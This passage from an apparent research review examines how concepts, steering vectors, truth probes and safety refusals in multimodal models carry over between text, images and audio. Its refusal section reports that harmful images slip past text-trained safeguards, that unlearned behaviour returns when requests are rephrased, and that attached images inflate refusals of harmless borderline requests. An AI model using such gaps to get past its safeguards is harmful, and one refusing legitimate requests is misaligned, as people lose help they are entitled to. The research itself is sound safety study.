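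Both the model and the sparse autoencoder seem to contribute to the separation between image and text features. In the model, the image and text directions for a concept can differ substantially while still having much in common. The autoencoder can then represent them with completely separate features, because it gives each direction its own feature and keeps only the features that fit best.

In audio, too, the result depends on the method of comparison. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares recordings with written descriptions, such as an angry voice with "The speaker feels angry". With whole activation vectors, whether the recording and description shared a label explained at most 9.7% of the variation in similarity. With only the neurons most specific to each label, it explained 9%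 to 92%, and more than with whole vectors in every combination of model and task. Neurons that are active for almost every input can dominate a comparison of whole vectors, even when a smaller set of neurons responds to the same concept in both modalities.

### Counting multimodal features

*Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (Lanza, Lee and Wermter, 2026) examined the first 5,000 of about 131,000 sparse autoencoder features in LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a language model that receives images through an adapter. For each feature, a larger model proposed a visual label from the five images that activated the feature most, and a textual label from the five pieces of text that did so. The researchers classified 2,291 features as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal.

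The count of 132 depends heavily on how similar the two labels must be. Of the 249 features with both kinds of label, 223 count as multimodal at a similarity threshold of 0.7, 132 at 0.8 and 23 at 0.9. Even if all 249 counted, they would make up less than 9% of the labelled features.

This suggests that features like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge are a minority in this model, at least among the features this autoencoder finds. But the method tests only labels, so it could miss a feature that responds to both modalities if the larger model described the five images vaguely. It could also count a feature as multimodal when its top examples match but the feature fails to respond to most other instances of the concept.

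### Different components for the same task

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad et al., 2025) compares the components that models use to answer the same question about text and about an image, such as how many bananas are in a list of words or in a picture. The researchers tested three models on five tasks. For each version of a task, they estimated how much each component affected the answer, then took the smallest set of top-ranked components that preserved more than 80% of the model's performance.

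On average, the text and image circuits overlapped by only 18%, on a scale where random circuits score 0 and identical ones score 100%. The overlap was close to zero in the part of the prompt that held the list or picture, 12% in the question and 38% at the position where the model gives its answer. The overlap between circuits for two differently worded text versions of the same task would be a better ceiling than 100%, because a model may have several interchangeable sets of components even within one modality.

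To test this, Nikankin and colleagues swapped components between the text and image circuits. The model performed about as well after they swapped the components that processed the question or those that produced the answer. But swapping the components that processed the list or picture worked no better than using random ones.

The two modalities could therefore still share some procedures despite the low overlap. But because the overlap is low, a circuit found with text may be an incomplete guide to how the model processes images. Switching off the circuit's components could stop the model from counting words but leave it able to count objects.

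Layer depth also matters. Internal states for pictures resembled those for matching text only in later layers, after the model had passed much of the picture's information to the question's tokens. Nikankin and colleagues copied the picture's later states back into earlier layers and ran the model again. Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about a third of the gap with text. Doing the same with text prompts usually helped less, so the extra processing alone does not explain the improvement.

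Speech seems to reach a text-like form in earlier layers than images do. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) describes a model that receives and produces speech. Its states resembled speech tokens in the first two or so layers, text tokens from there to about layer 25, and speech tokens again at the end. The comparison with images is loose because the measures differ and because speech already consists of words. Still, a probe trained on text will probably have to be applied at different layers for speech and for images.

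### Steering with vectors from text

Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, took steering vectors from text-only language models and added them to multimodal models built from those language models. In a first test, they gave a model a yellow-orange image and added a "red" vector to the internal states for the image. As they made the vector stronger, the model's answer shifted from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. Moderate strength produced orange, so the vector was not just making the model say "red".

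They then tried to improve the models' accuracy. To make a vector for spatial relationships, they averaged a text model's states at words that express them and subtracted the average for other words in the same sentences. Adding this vector to PaliGemma2-3B raised its accuracy on questions about where objects were from 76.0% to 83.3%. The best of 30 prompts written for the same purpose lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 74.0%.

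The best result came from adding the vector to the words of the question. Adding it only to the image states raised accuracy to 78.7%, or four more correct answers out of 150. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the vector has the same meaning in the image states. The vector may mainly make the model pay more attention to the part of the question about position. A vector for objects' attributes also helped with spatial questions, which suggests the effect was not very specific.

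Some gains were much larger on other tests. A counting vector raised Idefics3-8B's score from 59.8% to 94.0% on CLEVR, a set of pictures of simple shapes, but only from 66.5% to 68.5% on the harder Super-CLEVR. Oddly, the unsteered model did worse on the easier test, so the vector may have corrected a problem with how the model handled CLEVR questions, whether or not it also improved its counting.

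Vectors from the original language model will still work after training on images only if that training leaves the model's representations largely intact. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) provides some evidence that it does. Probes could decode the number of shapes from a text about equally well in models trained on images and in comparable text-only models. This supports reusing text probes on text, but it doesn't show that they work on images.

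Lin and colleagues tested whether a model's activations for text could be used to change what it reports hearing. They took the difference between its activations for two written descriptions, such as a happy and a sad speaker, and used it to shift the neurons that responded to "happy" in both text and audio. Given silence, Qwen2.5-Omni reported a happy speaker every time with this shift, compared with 20% of the time without it and 45% when the most effective set of random neurons was shifted instead.

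This kind of steering beat random sets of neurons for 42 of the 72 combinations of three models and 24 labels. It worked for 18 labels in Qwen2.5-Omni and 17 in Audio Flamingo 3, but only seven in DeSTA2.5-Audio. Developers had trained the first two models' language components on audio, whereas DeSTA2.5-Audio uses an adapter with an unchanged language model. The adapter may not be the reason for the weaker results, because DeSTA2.5-Audio also receives a written transcript, which can still reveal what language a person is speaking. In all three models, the direction of the shift came only from text, but choosing the neurons required labelled recordings.

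### Information that has no effect

Information that a probe can accurately detect in a model's states does not necessarily affect the model's output. In *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, Cho and Park (2026) gave three models the same multiple-choice questions with either a sound or a picture. They found a few directions in each model's final states from which a probe could read its answer. Two other directions helped predict whether the model would answer differently for the sound and the picture.

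Changing the state along those two directions affected the answer no more than changing it along random directions, but changing it along the answer directions had a large effect. The model began to give different answers for the sound and the picture when the researchers made this change for only one of them, but the answers mostly still agreed when they made it for both. Near the output, then, the same change has a similar effect for sounds and pictures, although other information there has almost no effect on the answer.

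*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang et al., 2026) found a similar difference between layers. In Qwen2.5-Omni, probes trained on audio and images read emotions in text best at layer 27. Adding a "joy" vector at that layer raised a measure of joy in the model's writing by 0.02, the same as a random vector. Adding it at four earlier layers at once raised the measure by 0.55.

Wang and colleagues describe this as a 26-fold difference, but they are comparing four layers with one. Layer 18 alone gave an increase of 0.15, about seven times that of layer 27, and its margin of error just included zero. The result is still a good reason not to choose a steering layer by probe accuracy.

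Their probes also carried over better for coarse distinctions than for fine ones. Probes trained on audio were 56% accurate at identifying which of five emotions a text expressed, compared with 20% for guessing. They were 85% accurate at distinguishing pleasant from unpleasant emotions, though that task has fewer possible answers. When the researchers removed the directions for how pleasant and how intense an emotion was, accuracy on the five emotions fell to 18%. These two broad properties therefore account for most of what carried over. Changing the modality also reduced accuracy by 26 points more than switching between two text datasets.

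### Probes for truth

A probe for truth or deception would be especially useful if it worked in every modality. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found directions in language models that separate true statements from false ones. Such probes might only pick up wording, so *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared published probes with a classifier that received the words but not the model's internal states. Both learned from statements about which number was larger or smaller, then judged Spanish–English translations. The classifier scored 49%, about the same as guessing, while the probes scored 97%. Two other transfers did not show the same pattern.

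There is good evidence that a truth probe can carry over between some topics in text, but it doesn't show whether the probe would detect a misleading photograph or a false caption.

Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, come closer to that question. They studied attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a prompt. For each head, they trained a probe to distinguish answers that fitted the given text or image from answers that didn't, and used the probe's accuracy as the head's score. The scores of a text model and its multimodal descendants correlated at 0.77 to 0.98. When they scored the two models on different datasets and modalities, the correlations were still 0.51 to 0.64 in one family of models, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for an unrelated model.

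Choi and colleagues then strengthened the heads that had scored well in the text model. This made its multimodal descendants less likely to describe objects that were not in the picture, and it worked about as well as choosing heads by the descendants' own scores. The text model's scores therefore helped identify which heads matter for images, and those heads kept some of their causal effect.

However, each model had its own newly trained probes, so the result does not show that one probe works on both text and images. The probes also measured whether an answer fitted the material provided, not whether the model was being honest. The heads probably stayed similar because training on images hardly changed their weights. This similarity is useful to developers, but it is not evidence that separately trained models converge, because these models inherited their heads from the same original model.

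A direct test would be to train a probe on true and false sentences, then apply it unchanged to pictures with true and false captions. To test for deception, the model would also have to represent the picture's content correctly and have an incentive to misdescribe it. Otherwise, the probe might detect only a mismatch between picture and caption, or a mistake.

### Checking a text-derived probe on images

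Suppose that researchers have a multimodal model and want to know whether a dog probe trained on sentences works on photographs. They could check it as follows:

1. **Hold out concepts.** Train the probe on sentences about ten breeds of dog, some vehicles, and wolves and coyotes. Test it on photographs of ten other breeds, other vehicles, and foxes and jackals. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) used held-out categories in this way to check that a probe had learned whether pictures and captions matched in general, and not just particular combinations.
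2. **Test it on new sentences first.** If the probe can't recognise the held-out breeds in text, its failure on photographs isn't evidence of a difference between modalities.
3. **Apply it to photographs without retraining.** Record its accuracy as it stands, then again after subtracting each modality's average state. If only the second score is good, a constant offset was the main problem.
4. **Run a shuffled control.** Assign the labels "dog" and "not dog" to the training concepts at random, retrain the probe, and repeat this many times. The results show how well a probe could do by luck. Testing the original procedure on a model with random weights can also reveal shortcuts that don't depend on what the model has learned.
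5. **Find the ceiling.** Train another probe on photographs of the training concepts, using the same layer and number of examples, and test it on the same held-out photographs.
6. **Score coarse and fine distinctions separately.** Telling dogs from vehicles is coarse, while telling them from foxes and jackals is fine.

If $a$ is the text-derived probe's accuracy, $f$ the average of the shuffled probes and $c$ the ceiling, the share that carries over is

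$$T=\frac{a-f}{c-f}.$$

With invented results, the scores might look like this:

| | Dogs and vehicles | Dogs, foxes and jackals |
|---|---|---|
| Text-derived probe | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Shuffled probes, average | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Score that 5% of shuffled probes exceed | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Probe trained on photographs | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Share carried over ($T$) | 0.84 | 0.27 |

The probe does better than chance on both distinctions, but on photographs it is closer to an animal detector than a dog detector. Reporting only the overall accuracy, about 77%, would hide this. If the photograph probe, which sets the ceiling, had scored only 0.65 on foxes and jackals, the likely problem would be that this layer holds little information about the difference, at least in a form a linear probe can read.

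To test the causal effect, researchers would need another experiment in which they add the probe's direction to the states for photographs without dogs. They would compare the result with the effects of random directions of the same size and of a direction learned from photographs. They should choose the layer where steering works best on a separate set of photographs. As in Murphy and Brostow's tests, they should also ask questions that don't name the object, such as whether it might bark. A probe that detects dogs reliably but fails this test could still be useful for monitoring, though not for steering.

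## Values learned from different data

Two learners share a concept of harm if both can recognise it and tell worse harms from milder ones. They can share this concept without caring about harm in the same way. A vet who inspects kennels and a man who organises dog fights may agree about which dogs are hurt, how badly, and which will recover, but the vet uses this knowledge to protect the dogs, while the organiser uses it to decide which can fight again. For the same reason, we can't determine whether a model objects to harm from a probe that detects harm in photographs.

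Two models can represent acts in the same way and still assign them different values. In an invented example, both models represent each act by the same two numbers, the harm it does to others and the gain it brings to the person who does it. The first model scores each act as its gain minus three times its harm, and the second scores it by gain alone.

| Act | Harm | Gain | Value to the first model | Value to the second model |
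|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return a lost wallet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep a lost wallet | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Steal a wallet | 2 | 3 | −3 | 3 |

The two models rank the three acts in opposite orders, even though their representations are identical. Every similarity score would be perfect, and a harm probe trained on one model would work on the other.

### Misreading what someone wants

A learner may need to share other people's concepts to find out what they value, though shared concepts don't guarantee shared values. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues generally that AI systems and people have to align their concepts before anyone can align their values. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) works out a specific version of the argument.

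In their example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, which people can reach only through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

The standard way to infer what people value from what they do is inverse reinforcement learning. The observer looks for the rewards $R$ that best explain a person's behaviour $\zeta$:

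$$P(R\mid\zeta)\propto P(\zeta\mid R)\,P(R).$$

This assumes that the person plans with a correct understanding of her surroundings. Rane and colleagues add the person's own understanding, $\tilde T$, as a second unknown:

$$P(R,\tilde T\mid\zeta)\propto P(\zeta\mid R,\tilde T)\,P(R,\tilde T).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice makes three trips. On the first, she can reach both places from the street, and she goes to the bakery. On the other two, she can reach the bakery only through the unlocked building, and she goes to the restaurant. When people think they can reach both places, they choose their favourite 95% of the time. The three trips then have these probabilities:

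| Alice prefers | Knows about the shortcut | Probability of the three trips |
|---|---|---|
| the bakery | yes | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 |
| the restaurant | yes | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |
| the bakery | no | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95 |
| the restaurant | no | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05 |

An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the shortcut uses only the first two rows and becomes 95% sure that she prefers the restaurant. An observer who starts out thinking all four rows are equally likely becomes 91% sure that she prefers the bakery.

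Rane and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated observers watching someone walk through mazes. The observer that accounted only for rewards was confidently wrong about the walker's preferences, while the one that also accounted for the walker's understanding was right. When 100 people were asked to infer the preferences, 70% were right in this difficult case, compared with 98% or 99% in three easier ones.

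They also give a bound on how much worse the first observer's plans can turn out than the second's:

$$\text{gap}\le\frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1 .$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\gamma$ is how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later, and the last term is the largest difference between how the world works and how the person thinks it works. The fraction $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 90 when $\gamma$ is 0.9, and 9,900 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. A small misunderstanding can therefore cause a large error when distant rewards matter, although we can't tell from a bound like this how large the error usually is.

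The argument is convincing, but it supports a slightly weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. The successful observer knows that the building is unlocked and that Alice thinks it is locked. So an observer has to be able to represent other people's concepts, but it doesn't have to adopt them. The example is also more about a missing fact than a missing concept. An observer without the relevant concept would be worse off. If Alice picked the red berries and left the green ones, an observer that knew berries only by touch could not consider that she was choosing by color.

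### Human-like similarities and value learning

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023), Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested whether a learner picks up human values more easily if it represents actions as people do. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a small coin from a shopkeeper. In the United States, 200 people rated how similar the actions were to each other, and another 200 rated them on morality, fairness, honesty and seven other qualities.

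The researchers then took a table of similarities from each of 20 language models and gave it to a simple learning program. The program made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions, and after each choice it received people's rating of that action as a reward. If it got a low reward for stealing a coin, it then predicted low rewards for any action its table listed as similar. Finally, it chose among the other 25 actions without further feedback.

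Models with more human-like tables made more moral choices among the new actions (a rank correlation of 0.63). The correlation was 0.61 for integrity, 0.41 for honesty and 0.35 for fairness. There was no correlation for an action's difficulty, perhaps because difficulty depends on who is doing it. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 20 models. Even the best model's table had a correlation of only 0.40 with people's.

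Wynn and colleagues got better evidence by intervening directly. When they gradually blended each model's table with the human one, every program improved. The program chose an action that people rated below the midpoint for morality 18 times in 1,000 when it used the human table alone, and 438 times when it used a table that compared actions only by the length of their descriptions.

However, people may have rated two actions as similar partly because both were wrong. In that case, the table of human ratings already contained some of the morality that the program had to learn, and the program would have benefited less from sharing concepts in general than from being given part of the answer.

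In a control experiment, the researchers gave the program the human table but rewarded it for choosing long descriptions. It made only 72 choices in 1,000 that scored below the midpoint for length among the actions it practised on, but it generalised badly, making 476 such choices among the new actions. The program could still learn to pursue a goal that people don't care about, even with human-like similarities.

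Similarity mattered much less when large language models played the game themselves. Most of the nine models averaged fewer than one immoral choice, which left little room for improvement, and the correlation with reward fell to 0.1. In a more demanding test, *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, trained four open models on one value at a time, and measured how this changed the models' adherence to the others. If a model chose honesty in 60% of conflicts before training on kindness and 80% afterwards, the effect was 0.5, because training had closed half of the gap to 100%.

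They then tried to predict these effects before any training. The similarity between a model's internal states when it acted on two values was a much better predictor (0.45, where the best possible score was about 0.89) than the similarity between the values' written descriptions, which predicted almost nothing (0.05). So how a model arranges values internally affects what it learns from training on any one of them. Two learners that arranged values differently could generalise the same moral lesson differently.

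The arrangements were similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is good evidence of shared geometry for values, but all the models learned from text, and probably from much of the same text. It doesn't show whether a model that learned about kindness from video would place it in the same position relative to other values.

### Refusals in pictures and speech

Developers do most of their safety training in text, often before they connect a model to images or sound. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested whether the training still works afterwards. They collected about 20,000 harmful images, generated a caption for each, and measured how often models avoided giving a harmful response. These are the results for guns:

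| Model | Original language model, caption | With vision added, caption | With vision added, image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 52% | 52% | 2% |
| InstructBLIP | 39% | 39% | 1% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 86% | 87% | 6% |

After vision was added, the models still avoided harmful responses to text but rarely did so for images. Xu and colleagues traced the failure to the layers where refusals begin, where the internal states for an image were too different from those for its caption to trigger a refusal. They then trained a model to bring the two closer together, without training it to refuse harmful images. The model avoided harmful responses to 9% to 31% of images, depending on the subject, which was still well below its rate for text.

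More carries over from text to images in newer models. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, studied Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL 3.5. For each model, they subtracted the average internal state for written requests it accepted from the average for those it refused. At most layers, strengthening this "refusal direction" made the models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones. But it also made them refuse many harmless images, and at one layer Gemma 3 refused 96% of them.

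This happened because any image, safe or not, pushed the model's state some way along the refusal direction. D'Incà and colleagues estimated this push from images of random colours and subtracted it. The direction they had found in text then separated safe from unsafe images much better. So these models have a partly shared representation of what to refuse, but the modality gap obscures it.

A model can also recognise what an image shows and still refuse to discuss it. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) found in *When Safety Overrides Vision* that an image still influences a model's text even when the model declines to answer. Recognising harm and acting on it are therefore partly separate in models too.

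There is less evidence on speech. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) reports that some models refuse harmful requests less often when the requests are spoken than when they are written. The direction of the difference varied by model in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026), where Phi4 gave slightly more toxic responses to speech than to text and Qwen2 did the reverse.

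Some researchers have tried to remove harmful abilities through further training, called unlearning. *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (2024) reports that unlearning with text alone also protects models against harmful images, and that adding images to the training brings no further benefit. Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, tested whether unlearning transfers from text to images and from images to text in three older designs. In LLaVA, 0.4% of harmful images still produced a harmful answer after unlearning with text, while 13.9% of harmful written requests did after unlearning with images. This difference makes sense if images pass through the language model but text doesn't pass through the vision encoder. However, more than half of the suppressed behaviour could return when the researchers changed how they presented a request. The training had apparently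 taught the models to refuse familiar forms of a request without removing the underlying knowledge.

### Borderline requests

Image and text models agree better on broad categories than on the items within them. If the same is true of harm, broad prohibitions should carry over from text to images more reliably than judgements about borderline cases. An offset would also affect borderline cases most, but for a different reason. In this invented example, a model refuses any request that scores above 1 for harm:

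| Request | In text | In images, with an offset | In images, with different fine structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cake recipe | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| The safe dose of a medicine | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| A cruel joke about a friend | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Help with hurting someone | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

The decisions about the cake and the violence don't change across the three columns. The offset makes the model refuse both borderline requests, but developers could correct this by subtracting 0.3. In the last column, the two borderline requests have swapped places, and no single correction would fix both.

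In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found an example of the first kind of error. They gave four commercial models harmless written requests, with and without a blank image attached. The borderline requests sounded harmful but weren't.

| Model | Refusals of neutral requests, without and with the image | Refusals of borderline requests, without and with the image |
|---|---|---|
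| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2%, 2% | 12%, 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2%, 2% | 12%, 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1%, 14% | 11%, 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0%, 2% | 16%, 13% |

The image was blank and identical every time, so it carried no information about any particular request. It seems to have lowered the threshold at which three of the models refused. This had some benefit, because the image also reduced harmful answers to requests that really were harmful by 5 to 18 percentage points. But the effect varied with the image's colour and size, which should not matter under a sensible policy about attachments.

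An offset like the one D'Incà and colleagues measured could explain this result. Both groups tested Qwen3-VL-8B, and a blank image raised its refusals of borderline requests by about 30 points. But a small version of Gemma 3 had the largest offset, while a bigger version refused only 7 points more often with a blank image. Measuring both effects in the same models would help test this explanation.

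There is less evidence of the second kind of error, in which a model ranks borderline cases differently depending on the modality. The clearest comes from *MM-SCALE* (2026), which compares how models and people rank several actions that could take place in the same picture. Models agreed with people 4 to 12 points less often when the evidence about one action was in the text and the evidence about the other was in the image than when both were judged from the same kind of evidence. The models may make different moral judgements in each modality, or they may just have difficulty combining two sources of information.

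Some borderline cases exist in only one modality. A shout of "shoot!" sounds alarming on its own but harmless over the noise of a basketball game. *AOR-Bench* (2026) pairs alarming speech with background sounds that make it innocent, to test whether audio models refuse too readily. A transcript leaves out the background sounds, so safety training on text can't teach a model to handle these cases.

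### The same dilemma in words and pictures

Broad moral considerations don't always carry over either. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, gave six models dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice some people to save others. The models decided each dilemma in three ways: from a short written description, from their own detailed caption of a picture of the scene, including the text printed on it, and directly from the picture.

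With descriptions and captions, most models chose to act more often when doing so would save more lives. Llama 3.2 chose to act about 10% of the time when acting would sacrifice ten people to save one, and about 60% of the time when it would sacrifice one to save ten. Given pictures, it chose to act 30% to 35% of the time, regardless of how many people would be sacrificed or saved. LLaVA-1.6 hardly ever acted when given a description but nearly always did when given a picture.

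The models could copy out the text in the pictures almost perfectly, and they mostly reasoned normally from their own captions. They therefore had the facts but used them less when deciding directly from an image. Yang and colleagues compare this to the difference between fast intuition and slow deliberation in people. A simpler explanation is that information from images reaches a text-like form only in later layers, so the model has less opportunity to reason about it. The pictures also looked like scenes from a video game, which may have made the lives in them seem to matter less.

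Models that judge differently from pictures than from text do not always judge worse. In text, the models preferred to save humans over animals, women over men, and poor people over rich people. All these preferences were weaker when the models decided from pictures. A weaker preference for humans over animals is a serious failure, but many people would welcome weaker preferences based on sex or wealth.

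More capable models were generally more consistent. The larger Qwen3-VL model changed its answers less than the smaller one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash weighed numbers of lives similarly in all three forms. But Gemini often refused to answer dilemmas given as text and almost never refused those given as pictures. None of the six models is among today's best, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

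People's moral judgements also depend on how a dilemma is presented. *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* reports that people are less inclined to put moral rules ahead of consequences when they read a dilemma in a foreign language. This does not show that they have a different concept of harm in each language. A model that judges a dilemma differently when it is presented in words than in pictures may likewise have one concept of harm and apply it inconsistently.

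### People born blind or deaf

Little research directly examines moral judgement in people born blind or deaf, so most evidence comes from studies of emotion and of how people reason about other minds. *The role of visual experience in the production of emotional facial expressions* describes a study in which 19 adults born blind, 21 with impaired vision and 20 with normal sight recalled events that had caused strong emotions. Blind and sighted people reported mostly the same emotions, but different causes. Sighted people's examples of disgust were mainly things they had seen, while blind people mostly described others behaving badly, for example by refusing to help them. This difference could reflect how others treat blind people as much as the absence of sight.

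Judging whether someone acted wrongly often requires working out what they knew or intended. *Social cognition in the blind brain* cites studies in which blind children had trouble doing this. But according to *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication*, delays in this ability occur mainly in children whose blindness has a neurological cause, and adults born blind use the same brain regions as sighted adults to reason about other minds.

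Early access to language may matter more than hearing for moral reasoning in deaf children. *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children* compares children who learned sign language from birth with those who started later. On moral reasoning questions in a task that relied on language, the early signers got 91% right and the late signers 70%. On a task that used little language, the scores were 73% and 74%. Both groups were deaf, so hearing can't explain the gap on the first task. The gap disappeared on the second, so the late signers may have had trouble following the questions rather than with moral reasoning itself. However, *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study in which deaf young adults were worse than hearing ones at understanding other people's beliefs, regardless of when they had learned to sign.

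### Whether values come mainly through language

Parents explain in words why it was wrong to hit someone, laws are written down, and developers describe in text how they want their models to behave. If people and models learn values mainly through language, their other senses or inputs should matter little. Blind and sighted people should then end up with much the same values, and a multimodal model should apply what it learned from text to any input. *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* makes this argument for models, on the grounds that all their inputs eventually pass through the language component. Transfer is stronger from text to images than from images to text, and people born blind reason accurately about colours they have never seen. Both findings support this view.

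Text alone is more likely to be enough for learning a moral rule than for applying it. A sentence can teach someone that it is wrong to neglect a dog, but to act on the rule they have to recognise a neglected dog by sight, sound or touch. A model that learned the rule from text can apply it to photographs only if it represents them similarly to the matching text. The representations may be similar enough for a starving dog in a cage but not for a dog that is slightly too thin. Developers can reasonably rely on text to teach the rule, but they need to check borderline cases separately in each modality.

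Comparing people born blind with sighted people would be a good test of how much of morality language can teach. If it teaches most of it, the two groups should agree about lying, theft and broken promises. Any disagreement should be greatest about wrongs whose seriousness depends on appearance, such as defacing a painting or spoiling a view, just as the groups' knowledge of animals differs most for colour.
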